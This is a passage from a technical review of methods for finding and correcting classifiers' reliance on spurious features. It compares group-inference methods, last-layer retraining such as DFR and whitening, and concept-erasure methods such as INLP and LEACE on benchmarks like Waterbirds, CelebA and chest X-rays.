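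The researchers also tried SPARE on nine broad ImageNet categories with no known shortcut. The classifier mistook many frogs for insects, and one of the insect clusters consisted of insects on green leaves. When the researchers then labelled the backgrounds by hand, they found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 85.4% for GEORGE and 82.6% for Just Train Twice. SPARE raised accuracy on the minority frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. However, all the reported accuracies for that group are multiples of 1/26, so the test may have included only 26 such frogs, in which case the gain is three images.

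*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters heatmaps instead of features. A heatmap gives each pixel a relevance score, computed by working backwards from the network's output and dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The idea is that images classified by their background will have different heatmaps from images classified by the bird, while features that don't affect the prediction drop out. This should work best when the attribute and the core feature occupy different parts of the image.

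ExMap then refits the last layer on equal numbers of images from each inferred group. With the same refitting, heatmap clusters beat feature clusters by 0.8 to 2.3 points on five datasets. The best-looking result, 92.5% on Waterbirds, is weak evidence for the clustering because ExMap clusters the validation images, whose backgrounds are already balanced, so even random clusters would produce nearly balanced data. CelebA is a fairer test because only 182 of its 3,056 blond validation images show men. ExMap reached 84.4% there, compared with 83.3% for feature clusters and 86.9% for refitting on the true groups.

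A fourth method, GIC, comes from Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*. It is the closest thing to a probe that needs no attribute labels. It needs a second dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions, and it fits a classifier to frozen features by minimizing

H(y, â) − γ KL(P₁(y | â) ‖ P₂(y | â)).

Here y is the class and â is the classifier's guess at the attribute. The first term, a cross-entropy, is small when â predicts the class well in the training data. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by γ, measures how differently â predicts the class in the two datasets. A core feature predicts the class equally well in both, so the second term favours an attribute whose correlation with the class differs between them. If the proportions are the same in both datasets, there is no difference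 for that term to measure, and GIC becomes an ordinary classifier.

Training with group DRO on GIC's groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 75.6% for groups inferred by an ordinary classifier and 89.9% for the true groups. On CelebA, about 92% of GIC's grouping mistakes were women grouped with men, typically women with short hair. These count as errors against the gender labels, but the hair-color network may have been responding to hair length rather than gender, in which case the inferred groups could be closer to the real shortcut than the annotated ones.

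The table gives worst-group accuracies for all five methods. Standard networks in these papers scored from 62.6% to 76.8% on Waterbirds, so small differences between methods mean little.

| Method | What it assumes | Group labels for tuning? | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Groups differ in features or scores after training | No | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Early errors are mostly minority examples | Yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |
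| Just Train Twice | The same | No | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| SPARE | The network learns the attribute first | Yes, to choose the epoch | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| ExMap | Groups have different heatmaps | No | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| GIC, with blended images | The correlation differs between datasets | Yes, to choose when to stop | 86.3% | 89.4% |

The third column matters most for a shortcut that nobody has labelled. Just Train Twice lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA when it had no group labels for choosing its settings. SPARE has less to tune because its theory limits the choice of epoch to the first few. But for its benchmark scores, the researchers still chose the epoch by checking the clusters against labelled groups.

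### When the attribute isn't much simpler

Just Train Twice and SPARE both need a period when the network has learned the spurious attribute but not yet the core feature. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods with and without such a period. They measured how well the inferred minority group A matched the true one B by the Jaccard score, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 1 for a perfect match. Both methods found the minority examples in the parity data, where the network learns the two features in separate stages. The best score stayed below 0.5 on the staircase functions, where the network learns the two features at the same time, and on a harder set of domino images.

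A method can improve worst-group accuracy even when its clusters have low Jaccard scores. GEORGE improved it by 13 points, although the precision and recall of its cluster for waterbirds on land imply a score of only 0.19. It is more worrying that worst-group accuracy did not improve when Qiu and colleagues retrained with extra copies of the inferred minority examples.

Several shortcuts at once cause a different problem. UrbanCars is a set of images of city and country cars in which the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the type of car. Chakraborty and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when the background, the object or both didn't match.

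| Network | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 8.2 | 14.2 | 69.0 |
| Last layer refitted with true background labels | 0.3 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| Last layer refitted with feature clusters | 7.0 | 15.4 | 63.4 |
| Last layer refitted with ExMap's clusters | 5.9 | 9.9 | 30.7 |

Correcting for the background alone doubled the accuracy loss from an unusual object. Clustering doesn't require choosing one shortcut in advance, and ExMap's clusters reduced all three accuracy losses. SPARE reduced them further in Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues' experiments, to 5.3, 3.1 and 8.9 points.

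### Naming a shortcut and then testing it

A cluster is only a list of images, so someone still has to work out what they have in common and then whether the classifier uses it. For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids the first step by starting with named patterns instead of clusters or probes. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.

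They applied this to MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The process had four stages:

1. The language model proposed 625 patterns. After removing duplicates and faulty code, 172 remained.
2. Statistical tests on one part of the data, repeated on another, identified patterns associated with a label. The researchers kept the ten best.
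3. For each pattern, they checked whether the classifier predicted the associated label more often when the pattern was present but the label was wrong.
4. One language model rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second checked the result. The researchers then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell.

In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct answer.

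The tests confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining. When the two sentences shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by 15.0 points on average. Removing negations such as "never" from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 7.9 points. Researchers had documented both shortcuts years earlier, so rediscovering them is a good check on the method.

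The pattern with the strongest statistical association, which pairs words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second, failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example. The average fall was 7.4 points, nearly the same as for negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

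On movie reviews, the procedure confirmed none of the 13 patterns it tested, which were all lists of words like "awful" or "superb". The classifier may still use such words, because the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment and so presumably replaced one negative expression with another.

The third dataset contains online comments labelled toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns consisted of words for religious, racial or other groups. Together they covered all eight identities that human annotators had marked except "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found only insults. Ravuru and Srivastava then used nine confirmed patterns to define groups and refitted BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with hand-labelled groups.

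Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect in these comments, lowering the probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. The test can show that a classifier uses a feature, but a person has to decide whether the feature is spurious. The measured effects are upper limits, because a rewrite often removes several patterns at once.

UNMASK can only find shortcuts that can be expressed in a line of code, which excludes topic, writing style and nearly everything in photographs. For images, Ravuru and Srivastava point to two methods from 2025. ShortcutProbe looks for directions in the representation but doesn't describe them in words. SpurLens compares a model's accuracy on images with and without a given cue, so it measures a correlation rather than the effect of changing the cue.

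### A procedure for an image classifier

1. Save the network's outputs after each of the first few epochs, and its full representations at the end. Early outputs help only if the network learns the shortcut before the core feature.
2. Cluster each class separately, using both the early outputs and the final features, and try more clusters than seem necessary. This will miss attributes that account for little of the variation within a class, and it may miss very small groups.
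3. Rank the clusters by accuracy on held-out images, and inspect the misclassified images as well. If the attribute matches the class in every available image, no cluster will stand out, however heavily the network relies on the attribute.
4. Compare images from the worst and best clusters of the same class, and write down every difference that might matter. People can't name what they can't see, such as whatever reveals a patient's race in an X-ray.
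5. Label each suspected attribute in a few hundred images, balanced by class, and fit a probe. If it does well on new images, it can help to label the rest. This step can't show whether the classifier uses the attribute.
6. Change the attribute in real images and measure the change in the class score. The result holds only for the edits tried, and only if they look realistic.
7. After any repair, start again from the first step, since a network that stops using the background may rely more on something else. The second search can miss the same things as the first.

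## Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

Once someone knows that a classifier relies on a shortcut, the cheapest repair leaves almost the whole network alone. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, works like this:

1. Train a network on class labels in the usual way, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Take a set of images with group labels that the network hasn't trained on. Keep every image from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
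3. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to these images, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. This kind of penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times and average the weights.

The smallest group in the CelebA validation set is 182 blond men, so each balanced sample has only 728 images. Without the penalty, the new layer could fit almost any labels, because each image has 2,048 features.

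| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after | Worst group with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| Online comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% | 69.9% |

DFR does about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets, and it needs group labels only for the validation set, while group DRO also needs them for the whole training set. However, DFR fits its last layer to the validation images, which group DRO uses only for choosing settings. Average accuracy falls because the shortcut helped with the majority groups, which dominate the average.

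Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on the original training images works less well than refitting it on new images. This is probably because the network has already fitted the training images, so their representations can contain details that identify individual images but don't help classify new ones.

### Are both features there to choose from?

If the representation encodes both the bird and the background, the last layer can use either. DFR therefore trains a new last layer on balanced data, where the background no longer predicts the class and giving it weight does not improve the predictions.

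Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether networks trained normally on Waterbirds can still recognize the bird by testing them on birds pasted onto plain grey. A network trained with the usual 95% agreement between bird type and background scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 93.7% on the worse of the two bird types against grey. A network trained without any minority images scored 38.4% and 94% on the same tests. They also found that the class scores for an image are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which they take as a sign that the network processes the two mostly independently.

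But these networks started from ImageNet weights, which already made the bird largely readable. The domino images are a better test because those networks started from random weights. The spurious attribute was a digit, 0 or 1, in the top half of the image. The core feature, in the bottom half, was one of two other digits, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset.

When the top digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer did nearly as well as a network trained on the core feature alone. When it matched in every image, every network had 0% accuracy on its worst group, but refitting the last layer on the second pair of digits raised that accuracy to 99%.

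That 99% is partly due to a lucky choice of task. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the top digits, then refitted the last layer to recognize the bottom half. Accuracy was 92.5% for the other digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. On clothes and vehicles, the networks trained on perfectly correlated images did no better than this control. So a refitted layer could reach about 92% on clothes even if the network had learned nothing from them, and on vehicles there was little for it to recover.

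### Better features or better weights?

Izmailov and colleagues used DFR for the comparison described earlier, in which group DRO lost its advantage once both networks had a new last layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Refitting also didn't improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the test images came from later years than the training images. So the last-layer weights from group DRO were apparently already close to the best for its features.

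Other training choices that seem to help also act mainly on the last layer. On CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues compared several strengths of the penalty on large weights. The network trained without a penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting the last layer, about five points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards. Stopping group DRO early helped a lot before refitting but very little after.

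The network's overall quality did matter. On Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images, networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. The best reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. But one large network scored 94.0% on Waterbirds without any training on Waterbirds, and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues reasonably conclude that Waterbirds is a poor benchmark for feature learning.

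### Where the improvement comes from

In 2023 LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported that refitting the last layer seemed to help even when the held-out data had the same group imbalance as the training data. This result doesn't fit this account, and Hill and colleagues, who include two of those three researchers, set out to explain it.

They first hypothesized that neural collapse would shrink each class in the training data to a point dominated by the majority group, biasing the original last layer. They expected that held-out images wouldn't collapse, and that gradient descent on them would move towards the *maximum-margin* classifier, the one that keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary. Under some conditions, that classifier has the best possible worst-group accuracy.

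The results supported neither part. Their measure of collapse levelled off well above zero, as described earlier. The refitted layer was still some way from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group was a poor predictor of the group's test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53 across the four datasets.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the refitting, while keeping the amount of data fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the standard network on the held-out data. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when the balance was worse. A refitted layer generally did about as well as a whole network trained at the same ratio, with the closest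 match on the online comments and the loosest on CelebA. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups aren't always the best choice.

The puzzling 2023 result has a more mundane explanation. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, whose backgrounds are much better balanced than the training set's. On CelebA and the online comments, the original networks had been trained with a form of class balancing that lowers worst-group accuracy, so refitting had more room to improve it. When Hill and colleagues refitted on data with the same imbalance as the training set and without class balancing, the gain disappeared.

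The same idea explains a method called automatic feature reweighting, which has no group labels for the data it refits on. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

exp(−t q),

where q is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class and t is a setting (there is also a correction for class size). Take the attribute-only network from earlier, at an agreement rate of 95%. It gives majority examples q = 0.95 and minority examples q = 0.05, so each minority example counts e^(0.9t) times as much. At t ≈ 3.3 this is 19, which exactly cancels the imbalance. A real network's probabilities are less tidy, and mislabelled images get extra weight too.

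So refitting the last layer doesn't remove bias by itself. It helps because it requires balancing only a few hundred examples instead of a whole training set. The balancing method also matters. On CelebA, discarding images from the larger groups consistently beat giving extra weight to the smaller ones.

### A linear layer prefers features that vary a lot

Without balanced data, a linear layer has another reason to use the background. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, point to the usual penalty on large weights. The layer minimizes

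(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w · xᵢ)) + τ‖w‖²,

where xᵢ is a centred representation, yᵢ is +1 or −1, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument takes three steps:

1. Find the principal directions u₁, u₂, … of the representations, and call the variance along each one λₖ.
2. Rescale each direction to have a variance of 1, and adjust the weights to compensate: zₖ = (uₖ · x)/√λₖ and vₖ = √λₖ (uₖ · w).
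3. The scores are unchanged, since w · x = v · z. But the penalty becomes τ Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ.

Each vₖ is the amount by which the score changes when the representation moves one standard deviation along direction k. The penalty on vₖ is divided by the variance along that direction. If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird has a variance of 1, the penalty for the same influence on the score is 25 times smaller for the background. The maximum-margin classifier is also biased toward high-variance directions.

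*Whitening* means fitting the layer to z instead of x, so that the penalty becomes τ Σₖ vₖ² and treats every direction equally. It needs no attribute labels. In the maximum-margin case, whitening is equivalent to minimizing the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more. This discourages margins that are far larger for majority examples than for minority ones, as in the two-margin example.

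Holstege and colleagues prove what whitening does in a simple model, where the core feature and the attribute each equal ±1 plus noise with standard deviation σ, and there are more irrelevant features than training examples. In the limit of many examples, the attribute's influence on the score, relative to the core feature's, is

(2p − 1)σ² / (1 + σ² − (2p − 1)²).

The ratio no longer depends on the attribute's original scale, but it still depends on the correlation. At p = 0.95, the ratio is only 0.05 when σ = 0.1 but 0.76 when σ = 1, because the attribute adds more useful information when the core feature is noisy. Whitening therefore removes the bias toward large features, but using a correlated attribute can still help the classifier fit the labels.

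On Waterbirds, a layer fitted to whitened features had worst-group accuracy 13.5 percentage points higher than one fitted to the raw features, and 23.6 points higher than one fitted to features each scaled to a variance of 1. Scaling leaves the correlations between features in place, so some directions still vary much more than others. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MNLI, where the shortcut is negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that the classifier may need them.

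Their validation data also contained the correlation, which makes their test stricter than most and the gain without group labels more convincing. The correlation also put DFR at a disadvantage, because their Waterbirds validation set had only 13 waterbirds on land, which limits a balanced sample to 52 images. Adding whitening to DFR helped on Waterbirds, but the benefit might be smaller with the usual balanced validation set. Whitening made no significant difference on CelebA and MNLI.

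Whitening can also hurt when there are about as many features as examples. Some directions then have almost no variance, and rescaling them amplifies noise that the last layer can use to memorize the training examples. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by correcting the variance estimates.

### When the core feature is noisy

A retrained last layer can use only the features that the earlier training preserved. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) found that whether standard training preserves the core feature depends on whether the core or the spurious feature predicts the training labels with less noise.

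They analysed a linear network with two layers. Let η_c be the standard deviation of the noise in the label once the core feature is known, and ηₛ that of the noise in the attribute once the label is known. The best prediction on the training data gives the core feature a share

α = ηₛ²/(η_c² + ηₛ²)

of the weight and the attribute the remaining 1 − α. Suppose the network combines them into a single feature in these proportions. A new last layer can only rescale it. To restore the core feature to full strength, it must multiply everything by 1/α, which leaves the attribute with a weight of

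(1 − α)/α = η_c²/ηₛ².

In the new data the attribute is pure noise, so this weight only adds error. The weight is ¼ if the core feature is half as noisy as the attribute, and 4 if it is twice as noisy. Ye and colleagues prove that when the core feature is less noisy than the attribute, the error after refitting is, in the long run, at most 1 + η_c²/ηₛ² times the best possible. When the core feature is much noisier, the error can be many times the best possible.

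In Waterbirds the species determines the label, so the core feature has almost no noise. Ye and colleagues added noise by flipping labels while keeping the background's agreement with the labels at 95%. The table gives worst-group accuracy on correctly labelled test images after refitting the last layer.

| Flipped labels | Features trained on Waterbirds | ImageNet features, no further training | Freeze then Train |
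|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 92.4% |

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Ye and colleagues defined the groups by background alone. The middle column shows that training on Waterbirds with 10% of labels flipped made the network's features less useful than they were before. Both last layers learned from equally noisy labels, but only the one on top of the trained features got much worse.

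Their remedy, in the last column, keeps a quarter of the features as frozen summaries of the pretrained network and trains the rest as usual. It loses half a point when the labels are clean and gains almost five when they are noisy. The problem was milder on CelebA, where accuracy with ordinary training fell only from 95.0% to 92.4% and the trained features stayed slightly better than the pretrained ones.

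A network can also encode a feature too weakly for retraining the last layer to make it dominant. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when an object's shape and texture conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of one such network on images with the original textures removed, which raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave a share of 81.4%.

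### A skin-lesion test

DFR's best results come from photographs of birds and faces, so *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests it on the skin-lesion images with coloured patches. Nearly half of the benign images have a patch, and none of the malignant ones do. Le and colleagues created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets.

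| Group | Before | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that the worst group improved from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before refitting. After refitting, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%.

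The last row doesn't fit the idea that the original network treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion, because pasting them onto malignant images didn't lower its accuracy. After refitting, the network was most accurate on malignant lesions with a patch. One explanation is that it can tell pasted patches from real ones. In the balanced data, pasted patches appeared only on malignant lesions and real ones only on benign lesions, so balancing the groups may have created a new shortcut. Removing real patches from benign images, or pasting patches onto both classes, could test this.

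Le and colleagues rely on heatmaps, in which some neurons responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch or to irrelevant parts of the image. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one, and the refitted layer kept some of these. They conclude that DFR doesn't remove every spurious influence, but warn that the heatmaps may be inaccurate. As with neurons that respond to water, a response to the patch doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. Refitting also set 96% of the new layer's weights to zero, but this is weak evidence because the penalty is designed to zero out weights and the balanced sample had only 240 images.

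### Features that mix the two

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the attribute's remaining influence. They used domino images, which pair a digit (the spurious attribute) with an everyday photograph (the core feature). For each image, they replaced the photograph and recorded how much the network's outputs changed, then did the same with the digit. The core feature's share of the total change measures how much the network relies on it. In a network trained without the spurious correlation, the share was 95.6%.

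| Part refitted on balanced data | Core feature's share |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9% |
| Last layer (DFR) | 81.6% |
| Last layer, with an extra layer before it | 83.0% |
| Last layer and last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Last layer and a new pooling step | 95.2% |

Chew and Wang trace the problem to pooling. A convolutional network computes each feature at many positions in the image, 49 in a ResNet-50, and then averages the results. They found that a feature at a single position usually responded to either the digit or the photograph, but the average, which is all the last layer receives, responded to both.

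The last layer can cancel the attribute a by adding b + a and b − a, as in the earlier example, so their conclusion that it must either keep a mixed feature, along with its spurious part, or lose the core part is too strong. But cancelling amplifies noise when the ratio of a to b is similar across features. Suppose the features are b + a and b + 0.8a, each with independent noise of the same size. Weights of −4 and 5 give exactly b, but they multiply the noise by √(16 + 25), or about 6.4. With few balanced examples and a penalty on large weights, the fitted layer will probably keep some of a.

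Deep Attention Reweighting avoids the problem by replacing the plain average with a weighted one,

hⱼ = Σ_r aⱼᵣ Aⱼᵣ,

where Aⱼᵣ is feature j at position r. A small attention module computes the weights aⱼᵣ from the image's own features, so it can ignore the digit before the average mixes it in. Someone still has to supply balanced data to train the module, along with the last layer. It also needs the attribute and the core feature to be in different places. In the coloured digits they share the same pixels, so no weighting of positions could separate them.

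## Can the attribute be erased from the representation, and at what cost?

Refitting the last layer reduces the weight on the background but leaves the background in the representation. *Concept erasure* changes the representation itself, so that a given kind of probe can no longer predict the attribute from it. One common method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the repeated probing and removal that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT. Each round fits a linear probe with weights w and replaces every representation x with

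x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w,

which makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every image.

This can go wrong in the earlier network with two features, b for the bird and a for the background, each +1 or −1. If the classes are equally common, the agreement rate is 95%, and the first probe has weights (0.5, 1), the first projection leaves only the combination b − 0.5a. Its average is 0.4 on water and −0.4 on land, so a second probe can still predict the background from it. The second projection then removes this last dimension, and the representation loses the bird feature as well as the background.

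### Probes that point the wrong way

Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that a probe for an unwanted concept can use task features even when the concept's own features would be enough. This happens because a maximum-margin probe depends only on the examples closest to its boundary. If the task features also predict the concept on those few examples, giving these features a little weight moves the examples farther from the boundary, so the probe uses the features. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes task and concept features in a way that later projections can't undo, and enough projections can remove everything, including the task features.

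Kumar and colleagues tested erasure on text classifiers that didn't use the concept because all their training examples had the same value of it. A good eraser should not change such a classifier. They kept the classifier fixed and ran INLP on data with various agreement rates. When the task was to spot contradictions and the concept was negation, accuracy fell to chance at every agreement rate above 50%. On two tasks with tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%.

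Stopping INLP when task accuracy starts to drop can still leave the classifier more dependent on the concept being removed. In one artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to remove was sentence length. When length agreed with the label in 80% of examples, INLP had made the classifier more dependent on length by the time accuracy dropped. Changing the length then shifted the predicted probability by about 25%.

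They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network together with a concept probe and penalizes features that help the probe. This reduced the classifier's reliance on negation, though a substantial part remained, and made no significant difference on the tweets. The probe's accuracy is not a reliable measure of whether the concept was removed, because a probe that recognizes only the class will still be right whenever the class and concept labels agree.

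### Erasing with a single projection

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method that doesn't need to fit any probes. It relies on a theorem that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. The "if" direction holds because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear probe's average loss on a group of examples with the same attribute value is at least its loss at the group's average representation. If all groups have the same average, the probe therefore can't beat a constant guess.

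An eraser therefore only has to make the averages equal, which is the same as making every feature's covariance with the attribute zero. Of all linear maps that do this, LEACE uses the one that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average representation, W whitens the features and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened features covary with the attribute. An attribute with two values has at most one such direction. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP had removed 360 and the erasure was still incomplete.

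The guarantee holds for the data used to fit the eraser, and only approximately for new data. It also covers only linear probes.

### What the correlation costs

In the example with two features, the background has a covariance of 0.9 with b and 1 with a. LEACE fitted to the training images turns (b, a) into

(b − 0.9a, 0).

The average of b − 0.9a is zero on both backgrounds, as the guarantee requires. But subtracting 0.9a also removes most of the bird signal from majority images, where b and a agree. If the final layer uses only the first feature, the margins are:

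| Images | Before erasure | Erased with training statistics | Erased with balanced statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Minority | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |

On balanced data the covariance between bird and background is zero, so LEACE removes a and leaves b alone.

The margins of 0.1 make the classifier sensitive to noise. If each original feature also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy after erasure with training statistics is about 56% on majority images and 99.8% on minority images, compared with 98% on both after erasure with balanced statistics. Refitting the last layer can't fix this, because erasure with training statistics leaves only the combination b − 0.9a plus noise.

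He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If the class and the attribute are correlated and no linear probe can detect the attribute, then any linear score that separates the classes on average must also vary with the attribute within at least one class. For example, a score that is higher for waterbirds and depends only on the bird would average higher on water backgrounds, because more waterbirds appear there. A linear probe could then detect the background. To cancel this difference, the score must average lower on water than on land within at least one class of bird.

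They measured how erasure affects performance on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which is a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROCs for one X-ray model's features. We calculated the third row from differences that He and colleagues report.

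| Test | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Collapsed lung with a tube vs neither, linear | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Collapsed lung without a tube vs neither, linear | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Tube, when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

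As in the example, LEACE hurt performance most on the cases that follow the correlation. Collapsed lungs with a tube had been easier to detect than those without one, but were harder to detect after erasure. The neural network's performance fell only slightly because it could still decode the diagnosis from what remained of the representation.

### Keeping the class while removing the attribute

The last column of the table shows the remedy that He and colleagues propose. Their version of LEACE makes the average representation equal for images with and without a tube within each diagnosis, rather than across all images. In the bird example, it turns (b, a) into (b, 0.9b). A probe can still predict the background from the bird, but the representation contains no other information about the background, and every margin stays at 1.

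On the X-rays, this removed about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss without making tubes noticeably easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The advantage depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most weakly correlated, the overall improvement over LEACE was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The method also needs enough examples that break the correlation, and only about 100 of the X-rays used to fit each eraser showed a tube but no collapsed lung.

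*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents SPLINCE, which makes every feature's covariance with the attribute zero, as LEACE does, but also keeps its covariance with the class unchanged. According to the paper, this tends to preserve average and worst-group accuracy better when the attribute and the class are highly correlated, in tests on occupations in biographies and on toxic text in several languages.

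In the bird example, however, SPLINCE only rescales the features that LEACE leaves. The first feature becomes (b − 0.9a)/0.19, which gives margins of about 0.53 for majority images and 10 for minority images. Their average over the training set is 1 again, but their ratio is still 1 to 19. For a two-valued attribute, both methods remove the same direction, so an unpenalized linear classifier refitted after either one makes the same predictions. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found AUROC differences of at most 0.009 between refitted classifiers. SPLINCE can still help when the old final layer stays in place, or when a penalty on large weights makes the scale of the features matter.

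*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) tries to avoid the slanted probe by fitting the attribute and class directions together and requiring them to be perpendicular. In the bird example, the correct directions are (0, 1) for background and (1, 0) for bird, so removing the background direction leaves the bird information intact. But the method assumes that the network's true directions are perpendicular. If they aren't, at least one of the estimates will be wrong.

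### Entangled features in a pretrained network

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, looked for such overlap in Waterbirds, using frozen features from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They used outlines of the birds to measure how strongly each feature responded to bird pixels and to background pixels, then trained a linear classifier on the features that responded most to the bird.

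This helped only a little, so they next trained a linear *autoencoder*. It splits the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder, and must reconstruct the original from all three. They repeated minority images during training so that all four groups counted equally, and penalized dependence between the bird and background parts.

| Features given to the linear classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
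|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 60.2% |
| The 100 that respond most to the bird | 67.7% |
| The autoencoder's bird part | 78.7% |
| The 20 main directions within the bird part | 81.7% |

Individual features specialize somewhat. Selecting features worked much less well when Darbinyan and colleagues first rotated the representation at random. But most of the improvement required recombining features rather than deleting them. For DINOv2, another pretrained network, selecting individual features didn't help at all.

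They also fitted a linear classifier to the original features using balanced test images, to estimate the best achievable result. It reached 82.9%, about the same as the best erased version. So erasure did no better than a well-chosen last layer on the original features, but it came close using only the imbalanced training set.

### Why traces survive and can return

After LEACE, the feature b − 0.9a in the bird example takes four values:

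| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| Waterbird | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Each value identifies one group, so the background can still be recovered perfectly. A linear probe fails because the value is lower on water for both types of bird, but waterbirds have higher values and are more common on water, so the two effects cancel on average. Three ReLU neurons followed by a weighted sum would recover the background exactly.

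Real features behave similarly. On the CelebA pairs, after LEACE, linear probes reached average AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, depending on the image model, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

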